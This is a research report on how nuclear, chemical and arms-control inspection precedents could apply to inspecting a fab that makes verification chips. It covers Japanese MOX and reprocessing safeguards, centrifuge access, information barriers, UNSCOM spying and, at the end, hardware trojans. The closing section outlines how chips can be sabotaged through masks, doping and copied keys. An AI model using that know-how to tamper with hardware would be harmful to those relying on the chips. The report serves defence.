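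Japan's uranium fuel plants moved to this system in January 2005, after the IAEA had found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in the country. The IAEA also allowed more time to detect diversion of some other materials, extending its target for used fuel from three months to a year. It did not do the same for plants making mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. According to Asano, Takahashi and colleagues in *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, this was because plutonium can go more or less directly into a weapon and because there were too few MOX plants to justify a standard approach.

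Monitoring at MOX plants is nearly continuous, but instruments do most of it. The IAEA's closest equivalent to the Votkinsk arrangement has been at reprocessing plants. At Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, it kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the reprocessing plant was running, and at Karlsruhe its inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock.

### Automated measurement at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility

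Japan built the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in 1987 to make MOX fuel for two experimental reactors, Joyo and Monju. It could process about a tonne of plutonium a year. Machines did much of the work, which protected staff from radiation but made the material harder for inspectors to reach. *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, describes how the operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, solved this by building measuring instruments into the plant's machinery.

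The first monitoring system, from 1988, checked canisters of powder on their way into and out of the store. As automatic equipment moved a canister, a detector counted the neutrons coming from the powder, which indicated how much plutonium was inside. A motion sensor recorded which way the canister was going, and a camera read its number. No inspector had to be there. After an upgrade in 2005, the monitoring system could send its data straight to the inspectors' office.

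Cameras also monitored the stores for powder and finished fuel, so inspectors only had to review the images there on their monthly visits. There were 11 of these visits a year, each taking two days and 14 person-days of work, plus a three-day full inventory once a year. Each time, the operator stopped production and moved the material into containers that inspectors could list and measure. Production stopped for a total of 25 days a year, and the plant's staff spent more than twice as much time on the inspections as the inspectors did.

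Near-real-time accounting reduced some of this work. If the material unaccounted for in pellet-making was within acceptable limits, the inspectors could measure only about a third as many items. This was reasonable as long as they had some independent check on the operator's figures, which the automatic instruments partly provided.

The monthly checks were fairly light. Asano and colleagues list an accepted 80 per cent chance that radiation measurements on a monthly visit would miss a diversion, compared with 10 per cent at the annual inventory. If a discrepancy persisted and each visit had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it, 11 visits would have about a 91 per cent chance of finding it, but they would take most of a year, and the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within a month.

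### The plutonium in the glove boxes

Technicians at the plant handled plutonium in glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. The designers expected about 1.5 kilograms of powder to stick inside each of the 17 boxes, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported in May 1994 that three boxes held about 43 kilograms. The operator's spokesman, Hironori Nakano, told Nuclear Monitor, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line" (*PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994).

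The IAEA had known about the build-up for years. Engineers and inspectors noticed it soon after production began in October 1988, and the operator and Los Alamos developed an instrument to measure it through the walls of the boxes. According to Lyman, the readings were uncertain by about 15 per cent. That mattered little while the amounts were small, but by 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for, so the uncertainty could exceed 10 kilograms. Even if nearly all of the plutonium was in the boxes, the IAEA could not say with 95 per cent confidence that no significant quantity was missing.

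The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, take out the plutonium and measure it chemically, but the operator resisted. On 9 May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a pressure group in Washington, published a letter asking the American government to call for the plant's closure until the plutonium had been recovered. A Japanese foreign ministry spokesman insisted the next day that the plutonium was not missing. Jinzaburo Takagi, a well-known Japanese critic of nuclear power, also doubted that anyone had taken it, but pointed out that other countries might think otherwise.

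North Korea, which was in a dispute with the IAEA over its own plutonium, soon used the affair to accuse the agency of favouring Japan. A spokesman for the country's nuclear department made the accusation in an interview reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/452* (1994).

The operator then agreed to shut the plant, recover the plutonium, replace the glove boxes and install better instruments. The work cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the unexplained amount to below 10 kilograms. Japan's figures for 2004 still included 11.8 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, and the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Data* attributes most of it to material stuck in glove boxes during fuel fabrication.

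The inspectors at Tokai had spotted the problem early, and nobody produced evidence of theft, but resolving it took about eight years because the only conclusive check required taking the plant apart. At Votkinsk, the Soviets could settle a similar doubt by opening a canister. An inspector who suspects a chip may face a problem more like the one at Tokai, since the most thorough checks destroy the chip.

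### Random inspections without stopping the plant

In 2004 the operator proposed replacing the scheduled monthly visits with random ones. The IAEA's advisory group on safeguards had recommended making inspections less predictable, and the operator wanted to regain production days lost to inspections. In May 2005 the IAEA proposed widening the scheme to the whole Tokai site. Japan and the IAEA agreed on the site-wide concept in March 2007 and put it into effect in 2008.

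Under Nagatani and colleagues' timetable, the inspectors would announce themselves at 8:30 a.m., the start of the working day. The operator would print an up-to-date list of its nuclear material within about 20 minutes and say which items it planned to process that day. The inspectors would choose what to check by 9:00, before any material moved. They would start with the items that production needed soonest. If a chosen item was already in a glove box, they would put portable cameras around the box and measure the item when it came out.

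Inspectors would make fewer than ten of these visits to the plant a year, each with two people for one day. This would take at most 20 person-days, down from 154 for the monthly visits. Production could continue during the visits, which would save the operator 22 working days a year. To compensate for the reduced inspection time, the operator would send in its accounts about once a week and automatic instruments would monitor material throughout the plant.

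A fab would also be very reluctant to stop for inspectors, so this is a useful precedent. But the random inspections did not cover waste or material stuck in the equipment, which was where the trouble had been in 1994. Inspectors checked those during the annual inventory and the breaks between production runs instead.

The plant has had little reason to make fuel lately. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) noted in March that the plutonium to be used in the 2026 financial year was still undecided, partly because Joyo was awaiting regulatory approval.

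### J-MOX, a much larger plant that has yet to open

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited is building J-MOX, a commercial MOX plant, next to its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. J-MOX could process up to 130 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year, and machines will run the whole process. In *J-MOX Project*, Chew, Emmer and colleagues (2024) expect the plant to be one of the most complex facilities the IAEA has ever safeguarded.

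The IAEA set up a team for the plant in 2005, when it received the first design information. Inspectors will rely on more than 50 cameras and more than 20 unattended systems that measure radiation from the material, all sending data to a central server. Software will compare the data with the operator's declarations. Several instruments are improved versions of those at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, where engineers are also testing a new instrument for finished fuel assemblies.

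The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office (the government's inspectorate) and the company each own some of the equipment and hire their own suppliers. The IAEA takes part in every step, from specification to maintenance, for any instrument that will be shared. A joint technical committee has met since 2006 to approve designs, test plans and results before work moves on. The company gave the IAEA's team virtual tours of rooms that had not been built yet so the team could decide where to put equipment.

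Construction of J-MOX, in Aomori Prefecture, began in October 2010 and stopped after the Fukushima nuclear accident the following year. Work on the main building resumed in September 2022, and the plant was about 17 per cent complete by the end of July 2024 (Aomori Prefecture, 2024). In August 2024 the company postponed completion to the 2027 financial year, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*. Under the company's January 2026 plan, the first fuel is due in the 2030 financial year.

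J-MOX will also need powder from the reprocessing plant next door. The company hopes that plant will recover its first plutonium under this plan in late 2027 or early 2028, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The reprocessing plant has an even worse record of delays than J-MOX. The company had changed its completion date 27 times by May 2026, when Aomori's governor said it would definitely slip again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

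These delays also cause trouble for inspectors, because the IAEA cannot install its equipment at J-MOX until the safety regulator has approved the plant. Chew and colleagues warn that equipment could age in storage and software could be out of date before the plant opens. J-MOX shows how much planning inspectors can do with a willing host, but it provides no evidence yet that the system works.

### The on-site laboratory at Rokkasho

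The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant since 2005. IAEA staff work there alongside staff from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-profit body that carries out most of the government's inspections. They analyse samples together or separately, but each side evaluates the results for itself.

Most samples are solutions from the plant's tanks. The analysts measure how much uranium and plutonium the samples contain, and the ratio of each to curium, another element in used fuel. Curium gives off neutrons that detectors can pick up from outside a waste container, so inspectors can use the neutron readings and the laboratory's ratios to estimate how much plutonium went into the waste.

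A reprocessing plant needs this laboratory more than a fuel plant does. Fuel plants mostly keep their plutonium in separate containers, rods and assemblies, which inspectors can count and check with radiation detectors. At Rokkasho, the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes in solution, so inspectors need frequent samples to track it. They could send these to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but only in tiny dried amounts and with a lot of paperwork. At Rokkasho they can analyse larger samples sooner, with less risk of tampering in transit, and return the leftovers to the process.

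The inspectors share the operator's sampling equipment, which sends vials through pneumatic tubes. The IAEA added a system that tracks each vial from the laboratory to the sampling point and back, checking that nobody has tampered with it and that the sample came from the correct tank. Because the equipment can sample only a few tanks at once, the IAEA could not take enough samples for a proper monthly check, so it planned smaller checks about every ten days.

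Lyman objected that a shared laboratory creates opportunities for tampering. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that each party in a joint laboratory control its own samples, instruments and software closely enough to reach an independent result. Lyman described the IAEA's partner as the plant's operator, but it is the Japanese inspectorate. The operator has a separate laboratory for its own accounts. IAEA and Japanese experts had reviewed that laboratory's methods several times since 2012, according to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014).

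### Authenticating shared instruments

Sharing an instrument with the operator saves money and space, but it gives the operator a chance to feed the inspectors false readings. J-MOX's operator will have an instrument that measures plutonium stuck in glove boxes, the problem that caused so much trouble at Tokai, and the IAEA wants to use the same detectors. IAEA engineers have to split the electronic signal so that each side gets a copy, and make sure that the operator has not altered it before the split.

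Ehinger and Johnson list ways to protect such data. Inspectors can put the detector's electronics in a sealed box that shows signs of any attempt to open it, and run the cables through protected pipes. The instrument can add a digital signature to each reading, a code that no longer matches if someone later changes the data. Inspectors still have to check that the detector is measuring the right material. They can test it with a sealed container whose contents they know, or measure the same pressure with their own portable gauge. They can also arrive unannounced and take a sample.

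Inspectors can also compare instruments with each other. If liquid leaves one tank, the level in the next should rise. At Karlsruhe, inspectors followed 25 tanks using paper charts from the operator's recorders. Nothing protected the charts from tampering, but the operator would have had to forge many of them so that they all agreed. Computers would presumably make such forgery easier today.

The operator should not see the inspectors' results before declaring its own, because it could adjust its figures to match. The government should not see them early either, in case it is working with the operator. Inspectors can delay access to the data until the operator has made its declaration.

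This proved difficult and expensive at Rokkasho. An international group of experts had recommended sharing instruments there, partly to save money, but most of the systems were designed with few protections, and adding them later raised the cost considerably. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have their own instruments wherever possible, though they accept that a crowded plant will always require some sharing.

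A fab's measuring tools are expensive and closely tied to its production line, so inspectors there would probably have to share them too. They would also have to trust the chips in the electronics that sign the data before they had any jointly supervised chips to use.

### Inspectors from an international body

A host will tolerate much more from inspectors who work for an international organisation with staff from many countries, as those at Rokkasho do, than from inspectors who work for its main military rival, as those at Votkinsk did. Japan has supplied the IAEA's J-MOX team with an expert who previously worked on the same plant for Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited. He reviews technical documents and helps the two sides understand each other. Los Alamos is developing the glove-box instrument at J-MOX under contract to the company. Either arrangement would be hard to imagine between the United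 States and China at a plant making verification chips.

Lyman quotes members of the team that designed the system at Rokkasho, who said the most important factor in its success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman concludes that even a very sophisticated system would probably fail if they were adversaries. The missile inspections suggest that this is too pessimistic when inspectors only have to measure a few large objects. Lyman's conclusion is more persuasive for a plant where inspectors depend on the operator's drawings, records and instruments every day.

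Rival states could ask an international body to inspect a fab, and the host might find that body's inspectors easier to admit than its rivals' own. But each state would have to trust the body's judgement about chips meant for that state's own data centres. The host would also have to let in people who could learn its process secrets. Ehinger and Johnson report that even in Japan, the IAEA had continuing trouble getting information about how plants worked, because operators often considered it proprietary.

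## How inspectors have been let in without giving away secrets

Hosts have mainly used two methods to protect their secrets from inspectors. The first is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits on routes, views, instruments and records. The second is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

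Under managed access, the host limits what inspectors can see, for example by putting a sheet over a machine before they arrive. An information barrier lets a detector measure the machine but shows inspectors only a simple result, such as a red or green light. The limits on the CargoScan X-ray machine at Votkinsk were a form of managed access, because the inspectors still saw a real image of part of the missile.

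When a machine is covered, inspectors at least know what they have not seen. If a device instead checks the secret object and shows them a green lamp, they get an answer about the object itself but have to trust the device.

### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment plants are probably the closest industrial precedent for a fab. They spin uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the concentration only slightly, so pipes connect many of them in groups called cascades. The owners keep the centrifuge design secret from competitors, and their governments protect it because it could help another country make a bomb.

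Inspectors worry that a plant licensed to make reactor fuel will make highly enriched uranium for weapons. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, notes that a centrifuge plant can switch to making it far faster than the older gaseous diffusion plants could. So checking only the cylinders that enter and leave is not enough.

When IAEA inspectors first asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, they were told to stay outside, a former negotiator recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from PNNL, an American government laboratory. He says the inspectors could not give assurance from outside that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disputes like this delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade.

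Six countries with centrifuge technology set up that project in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The six were the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The last three shared their technology through a joint company, Urenco, but Walker found that even they struggled to agree with each other. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. Companies or states that own secrets in the same fab may also struggle to agree.

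Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, examined options for inspecting a centrifuge plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, purposes, locations and working methods to ten strategies. In the most intrusive, inspectors would carry instruments around the centrifuge hall every week or month. The least intrusive would rely on detectors taking readings from the roof or through ports in the wall, and inspectors would rarely go in.

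Gordon and colleagues also considered having a plant employee carry a camera around the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would choose the order of the shots, and a clock in the camera would show how long the employee took to walk from one to the next. They rejected this because the host would control the camera and could misrepresent its location. They preferred fixed cameras, whose position and field of view the inspector could check.

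On 4 February 1983 the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the halls, combined with inspections outside them. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* records that the approach was meant to apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment mattered because no company wanted to reveal more than its competitors did.

According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors typically go in 4 to 14 times a year, at times the host cannot predict, and expect to enter within two hours of asking. They follow agreed routes with escorts. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so a cheating host can predict some periods when no inspector will come.

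Inside the cascade hall, inspectors look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or take it out. They also check whether anyone has joined cascades end to end, which would raise the enrichment. They can measure the enrichment of the gas through the walls of the pipes and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium for analysis. The IAEA's rules also provide for gas samples from the hall, but hosts seldom allow them.

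Inspectors compare the hall with an album of reference photographs to spot changes in the pipework. The album would be valuable to a competitor, so it stays at the plant in a secure enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. The inspectors do not need to see the internal design of the rotors and bearings or how the machines operate, and these stay secret.

Two hours gives the host time to cover sensitive equipment but probably not to rebuild a cascade. The frequency of visits is a weaker point, because the IAEA aims to detect the production of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. If visits were random, four a year would give about a 28 per cent chance of at least one in a given month, and 14 would give about 69 per cent. Wiping surfaces for samples helps to make up for this, because traces of highly enriched uranium can remain after the host has put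 the pipes back.

Durst and colleagues advise designers to label the connecting pipes and run them overhead in clear view or under hatches that inspectors can open. Inspectors can then see the pipework without seeing much else. Better instruments can make secrets harder to protect, though. The IAEA has begun to survey newer plants with a laser scanner, which makes changes easier to detect but also records intricate details of the design.

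*Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) points out that the 1983 approach also did not deal with undeclared feed. A host could bring in unrecorded uranium, enrich it to the normal level and send it to a secret plant for further enrichment, and the pipes in the hall would still look as they should. The IAEA later added random inspections and the electronic "mailbox" declarations that it also uses at Japanese fuel plants.

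Giving inspectors limited access to a centrifuge hall works because the most serious violation would change something they can see and that isn't very secret. A hardware trojan in a chip would leave no such visible sign.

### American and Russian monitors at each other's uranium plants

In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. According to The Moscow Times (2013), the fuel generated nearly a tenth of American electricity for much of the next two decades, and the last shipment left St Petersburg in November 2013.

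The Americans wanted evidence that the uranium came from weapons, and the Russians wanted evidence that it would not go back into them. Each side therefore sent monitors to the other's plants. *HEU Transparency Program* describes American access to four Russian plants. Monitors visited three of them periodically and had continuous access to the fourth, at Novouralsk in the Urals, through a permanent office. The office opened in 1996 and closed only for Christmas and an occasional week.

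*U.S. Transparency monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU purchase agreement* explains that the monitors could watch workers convert the weapons uranium into gas and blend it down. They used radiation instruments to confirm that the uranium was highly enriched, and they received the plants' processing and accounting documents. American equipment also monitored the blending. The plants were in closed cities. *U.S. Purchase of Russian HEU* (1999), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes these cities as geographically isolated and restricted.

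Russian monitors had a permanent office at the enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, and could visit five American plants that turned the uranium into fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), which supplied some of the American monitors, notes that the Russians also had access to a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The monitors could follow the uranium's paperwork as far as an American power station.

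The two rivals thus had monitors inside each other's working nuclear plants for most of two decades, much closer to the production process than the missile inspectors at Votkinsk were. This was partly because Russia was earning hard currency and the United States was getting fuel, which gave both a motive to keep the monitoring going. A fab that made verification chips for both sides might create a similar motive, provided neither could easily get the chips elsewhere.

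The monitors could follow the uranium through conversion and blending without learning how a centrifuge worked. They did not watch the Russians take warheads apart, which was the most sensitive step, so they could not trace a particular batch to a particular weapon. The United States accepted this weaker evidence of where the uranium came from.

### Protecting companies' secrets in chemical plants

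Chemical weapons inspectors often deal with private companies. A plant that makes pesticides or medicines may use ingredients that could also make a nerve agent, and its recipes may be worth a great deal to competitors. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, sets out managed access most fully for challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another of cheating.

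The inspectors and the host negotiate where the inspectors can go and what they can do there. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the treaty. The inspectors' analysers have a "blinded" mode that works as an information barrier by reporting only matches with a list of such chemicals.

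The host can also ask for random selective access. The inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms in a building, and see only those. If a host is hiding something in one of 20 similar rooms and the inspectors choose five, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. That may deter a host with a lot to lose. The host keeps most of the plant's secrets but cannot decide which ones.

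A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the alleged violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This duty makes it harder to use secrecy as an excuse, because the inspectors can keep asking for another way to settle the question. They may still disagree with the host about what is reasonable.

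Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections at chemical plants, so companies have at least become used to having them on site, but those visits usually involve much less suspicion than a challenge inspection would.

Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each state also receives the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to accept or reject them. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. However, the organisation is not liable if an inspector breaks this agreement, so a company whose secrets leaked could not claim compensation from it.

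*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, partly because the OPCW has experience with industry. It also warns about staffing, since international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and the OPCW makes its staff leave after seven years. That limit could also worry a chip company, because an inspector who has spent years in its fab might go on to work for a competitor.

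### Torland, Luvania and the green light

Nuclear warheads are a harder case because even a routine measurement can reveal design secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that containers held plutonium from weapons without learning its exact composition or shape.

Their solution was to measure a few attributes and compare them with agreed thresholds. A gamma-ray detector would show whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and a neutron detector would help to show whether its mass exceeded a certain amount. When the device measured secret material, inspectors would see only coloured lights, but it could display its full readings for non-secret test material so that they could check that it worked. The three parties made a lot of technical progress, but the IAEA never began inspections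 under the scheme.

Britain and Norway took up the idea in 2007. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one from each country, based on a joint design. A detector recorded the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container, and software compared them with those expected from the declared material. The device showed a green light if enough of the material was present and a red light if not, then deleted the readings.

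The early prototypes tested for cobalt-60, a safer substitute for plutonium. A later version tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that engineers tested this version on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014.

One yes-or-no answer about whether the secret ratio is above a threshold reveals very little, but the threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it between measurements, they could keep halving the range in which the ratio might lie. Ten measurements would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. Tolk (2007) points out in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that the time a measurement takes can also reveal information, because a stronger radioactive source produces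 a result sooner.

Britain and Norway also rehearsed managed access in a 2009 exercise in Norway. Norway played Torland, an imaginary nuclear power dismantling a mock bomb, and Britain played Luvania, whose inspectors monitored the work. Giving Norway the role of the nuclear power reduced the risk that the British would reveal real weapons secrets.

The Luvanian inspectors had to hand over their phones and watches, change into Torland's clothes (a step the exercise only simulated) and pass through a metal detector. They wrote in numbered notepads that Torland's staff checked at the end of each visit. Torland supplied the equipment, and its staff took the measurements. To make the seals hard to forge, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue, put it on each seal and photographed the random pattern. These seals and other checks let them maintain a chain of custody for the bomb's parts.

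In December 2010 the players swapped roles and moved to a British nuclear weapons site. The host, Torland, put security first and gave information only when asked. The Norwegians, now playing the Luvanian inspectors, got no plans of the building and misunderstood what it was for. They could not work out how someone might smuggle material out. Because Torland would not explain how its containers were built, the inspectors also could not judge whether their seals would work or whether Torland could fool the radiation detector.

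*The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012) reports that the inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. Safety rules had limited them more than they expected. The organisers still concluded that foreign inspectors could enter a high-security site if both sides agreed on detailed procedures first. They also recommended making several preparatory visits and reviewing why each piece of information was secret, since some might be safe to share.

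The exercises also left unsolved what Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, calls the "initialisation problem". The inspectors could follow an object through every stage of dismantling, but could not be sure that it had been a real bomb at the start. In a fab, an unbroken chain of custody would likewise be of little use if the design already contained a trojan.

### Who can trust the device that keeps the secret?

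An information barrier raises the same two concerns as a verification chip. The host needs to know that it leaks no secrets, which Tolk calls certification, and the inspectors need to know that its output is accurate, which he calls authentication. Closer access to the device may help the inspectors extract secrets, and more control over it may help the host cheat.

Testing cannot settle the matter, because the device might contain what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", a hardware trojan or its software equivalent. He recommends simple devices made of separate modules, with software that everyone can read. The British and Norwegian designers followed much the same principles.

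Tolk also suggests choosing devices at random. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors pick three to take apart and one to use. If the host has altered one device, the inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of taking it apart and a 10 per cent chance of using it. If the host has altered all ten, they are certain to take apart an altered one. In either case, they catch the host only if they recognise the alteration.

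Random selection also has to happen before the device measures anything secret. Afterwards the device might contain traces of the measurement, so the host will not let the inspectors take it away. In the British and Norwegian design, the inspectors could examine every module after use except the one that processed the data, the one they would most want to see. From then on they have to rely on seals to show that nobody has altered it.

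Another of Tolk's suggestions is to buy parts anonymously, so that the supplier does not know which ones to tamper with. This protects the buyer from the supplier, but it does not protect the other side from the buyer. The British and Norwegian prototypes used ordinary commercial electronics, so both countries were ultimately trusting whoever had made the chips. (Some researchers would use very old chips for this reason.)

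At a plant that makes verification chips, an information barrier might check a secret part of the process and report only that it matched an approved record. But the barrier would itself need chips that both sides trusted, and they would be building the plant because they had none. This problem may be solvable, because a simple device with a few large, slow chips would be much easier to check than the plant's own products. Some other method would still have to provide the first trusted parts.

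### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

These methods guard against inspectors picking up secrets in the course of their work. But in Iraq in the 1990s, a government used the inspections to spy.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect everything except the nuclear programme, which the IAEA inspected. UNSCOM had very few staff of its own and borrowed experts from governments, which often kept paying them. It also depended on governments for intelligence and equipment.

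Iraq hid documents and materials and moved them when inspectors approached. UNSCOM began listening to the Iraqi security services' radio traffic in the mid-1990s to find out how. Scott Ritter, the former Votkinsk inspector, helped run the operation. The units that hid weapons documents also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help someone plan a coup as well as find missile files.

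American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had gone further, and that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Ritter complained that the Americans had also taken over the radio listening and kept much of the intelligence. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM do its job.

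By then the inspections had ended. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The targets included security organisations that the inspectors had been studying. Iraq never let UNSCOM back. For years it had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and it could now cite evidence for the accusation.

Managed access would not have prevented this. Iraq and UNSCOM had agreed on special rules for sensitive sites, including limits on how many inspectors could enter at first, but the hidden equipment could pick up radio signals from outside those sites. Equipment checks like those at Votkinsk and Magna would have offered better protection, but Iraq had to let UNSCOM import its equipment freely. Iraq also had no inspectors in the United States, so it could not retaliate in kind.

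In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no intelligence in return. These changes made it harder for a government to use the inspectors as spies, though inspectors employed by the UN could still pass on what they remembered.

A fab's owner could reasonably ask for all of these protections. It could supply the inspectors' equipment or examine it in advance, ban radio transmitters, and keep images and measurements on site under joint seal. Controlling what an experienced chip engineer remembers after months in the plant would be much harder. Baker observes that in nuclear arms control, states accepted some risk from simply having inspectors present. However, the missile inspectors spent most of their time outside the gate.

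Neutral inspectors would reduce the risk of spying, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the two-party arrangements they studied relied on the parties' own inspectors. The United States and China would probably want to use their own too. If so, the host should assume that whatever the inspectors see will reach their government, and decide what to show them accordingly.

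## Hidden changes to a chip and how well they can be detected

Inspectors in a fab that makes verification chips would be looking for hidden changes that the fab's own tests are not designed to find. A chip can be untrustworthy for several reasons, and only some of them are hardware trojans.

### Trojans, bugs, weaknesses and counterfeits

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip. A bug is an accident, though it may let an attacker in just as easily. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, a report on a 2013 workshop of chip and software experts, treats bugs as more likely than trojans. A design weakness is a poor choice that the chip implements as designed, such as a test connection left open. A counterfeit is a chip sold as something it isn't, such as a used part relabelled as new, and may work perfectly well. Trojans can also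 be present in genuine chips.

A trojan differs from a bug only in being intentional, and inspectors can't determine intent by examining a chip under a microscope. An engineer could disguise a deliberate way in as an ordinary mistake. Inspectors would therefore probably have to insist on fixing any way in, whether or not they could prove it was deliberate.

There is little public evidence about real hardware trojans. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that nobody had found one outside a laboratory, and Puschner, Kison and colleagues still noted the lack of public case studies in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Intelligence agencies may know more. The published experiments mostly test whether researchers can find changes that other researchers have made.

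### Who could change a chip, and how

The designer has the most freedom to make hidden changes, because everyone later in the chain is supposed to reproduce the design exactly. Besides the design company itself, Becker and colleagues list malicious employees, hackers and blocks of circuitry bought from other firms as possible sources of such changes.

A mask maker sees only the shapes in the finished layout, with no explanation of what each one does, so a saboteur at the mask shop would have to work out which part of the chip to change. The change would appear on every chip printed with that mask.

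The fab can also alter the layout or the masks, and it controls the materials and the process. It might change only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* gives the example of a fab that uses a separate mask for a few bank cards in a batch. A buyer who took a few cards apart would probably find nothing wrong.

Companies that test and package chips handle them after the circuits are finished. They would struggle to change a transistor, but they could swap the whole chip for an altered copy. They might also copy its secret key, the number the chip uses to sign its reports. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains, points out that anyone who generates this key and loads it into the chip can keep a copy. That person could then forge the chip's reports even if nothing is physically wrong with the chip. The essay recommends that chips generate their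 own keys.

The most obvious kind of trojan is added circuitry, which can go in the empty areas that most layouts contain. Flashbots estimates that a digital trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 logic gates to recognise that number. Those gates are a tiny part of a chip with millions, but inspectors can look for them. A saboteur could instead reroute wires or replace one component with another, which changes the chip's behaviour without adding parts.

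Analogue additions can be much smaller than digital ones. A digital circuit treats every signal as a 0 or a 1, while an analogue circuit responds to the quantities in between, such as an amount of stored charge, so one added analogue component can replace many digital ones.

Doping means mixing small amounts of other elements into silicon to set how it conducts. Changing the mix can stop a transistor from working normally without adding any parts to the chip or altering the transistor's shape or wiring.

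Designers can try to lay out a chip so that a saboteur has no room to insert a hidden change. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, defended layouts against three attackers. The contest used a 7-nanometre process. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes that pack transistors more tightly. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

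### Why factory tests miss trojans

A factory tester feeds patterns of signals into a chip and compares the output with what is expected. This is a good way to find broken chips. CCC and SRC observe that the industry checks whether a chip does what its designers intended, but does not ask "Does it do anything else?" Specifications describe what the chip should do and usually leave out what it shouldn't, so the tester has nothing to compare unexpected behaviour with.

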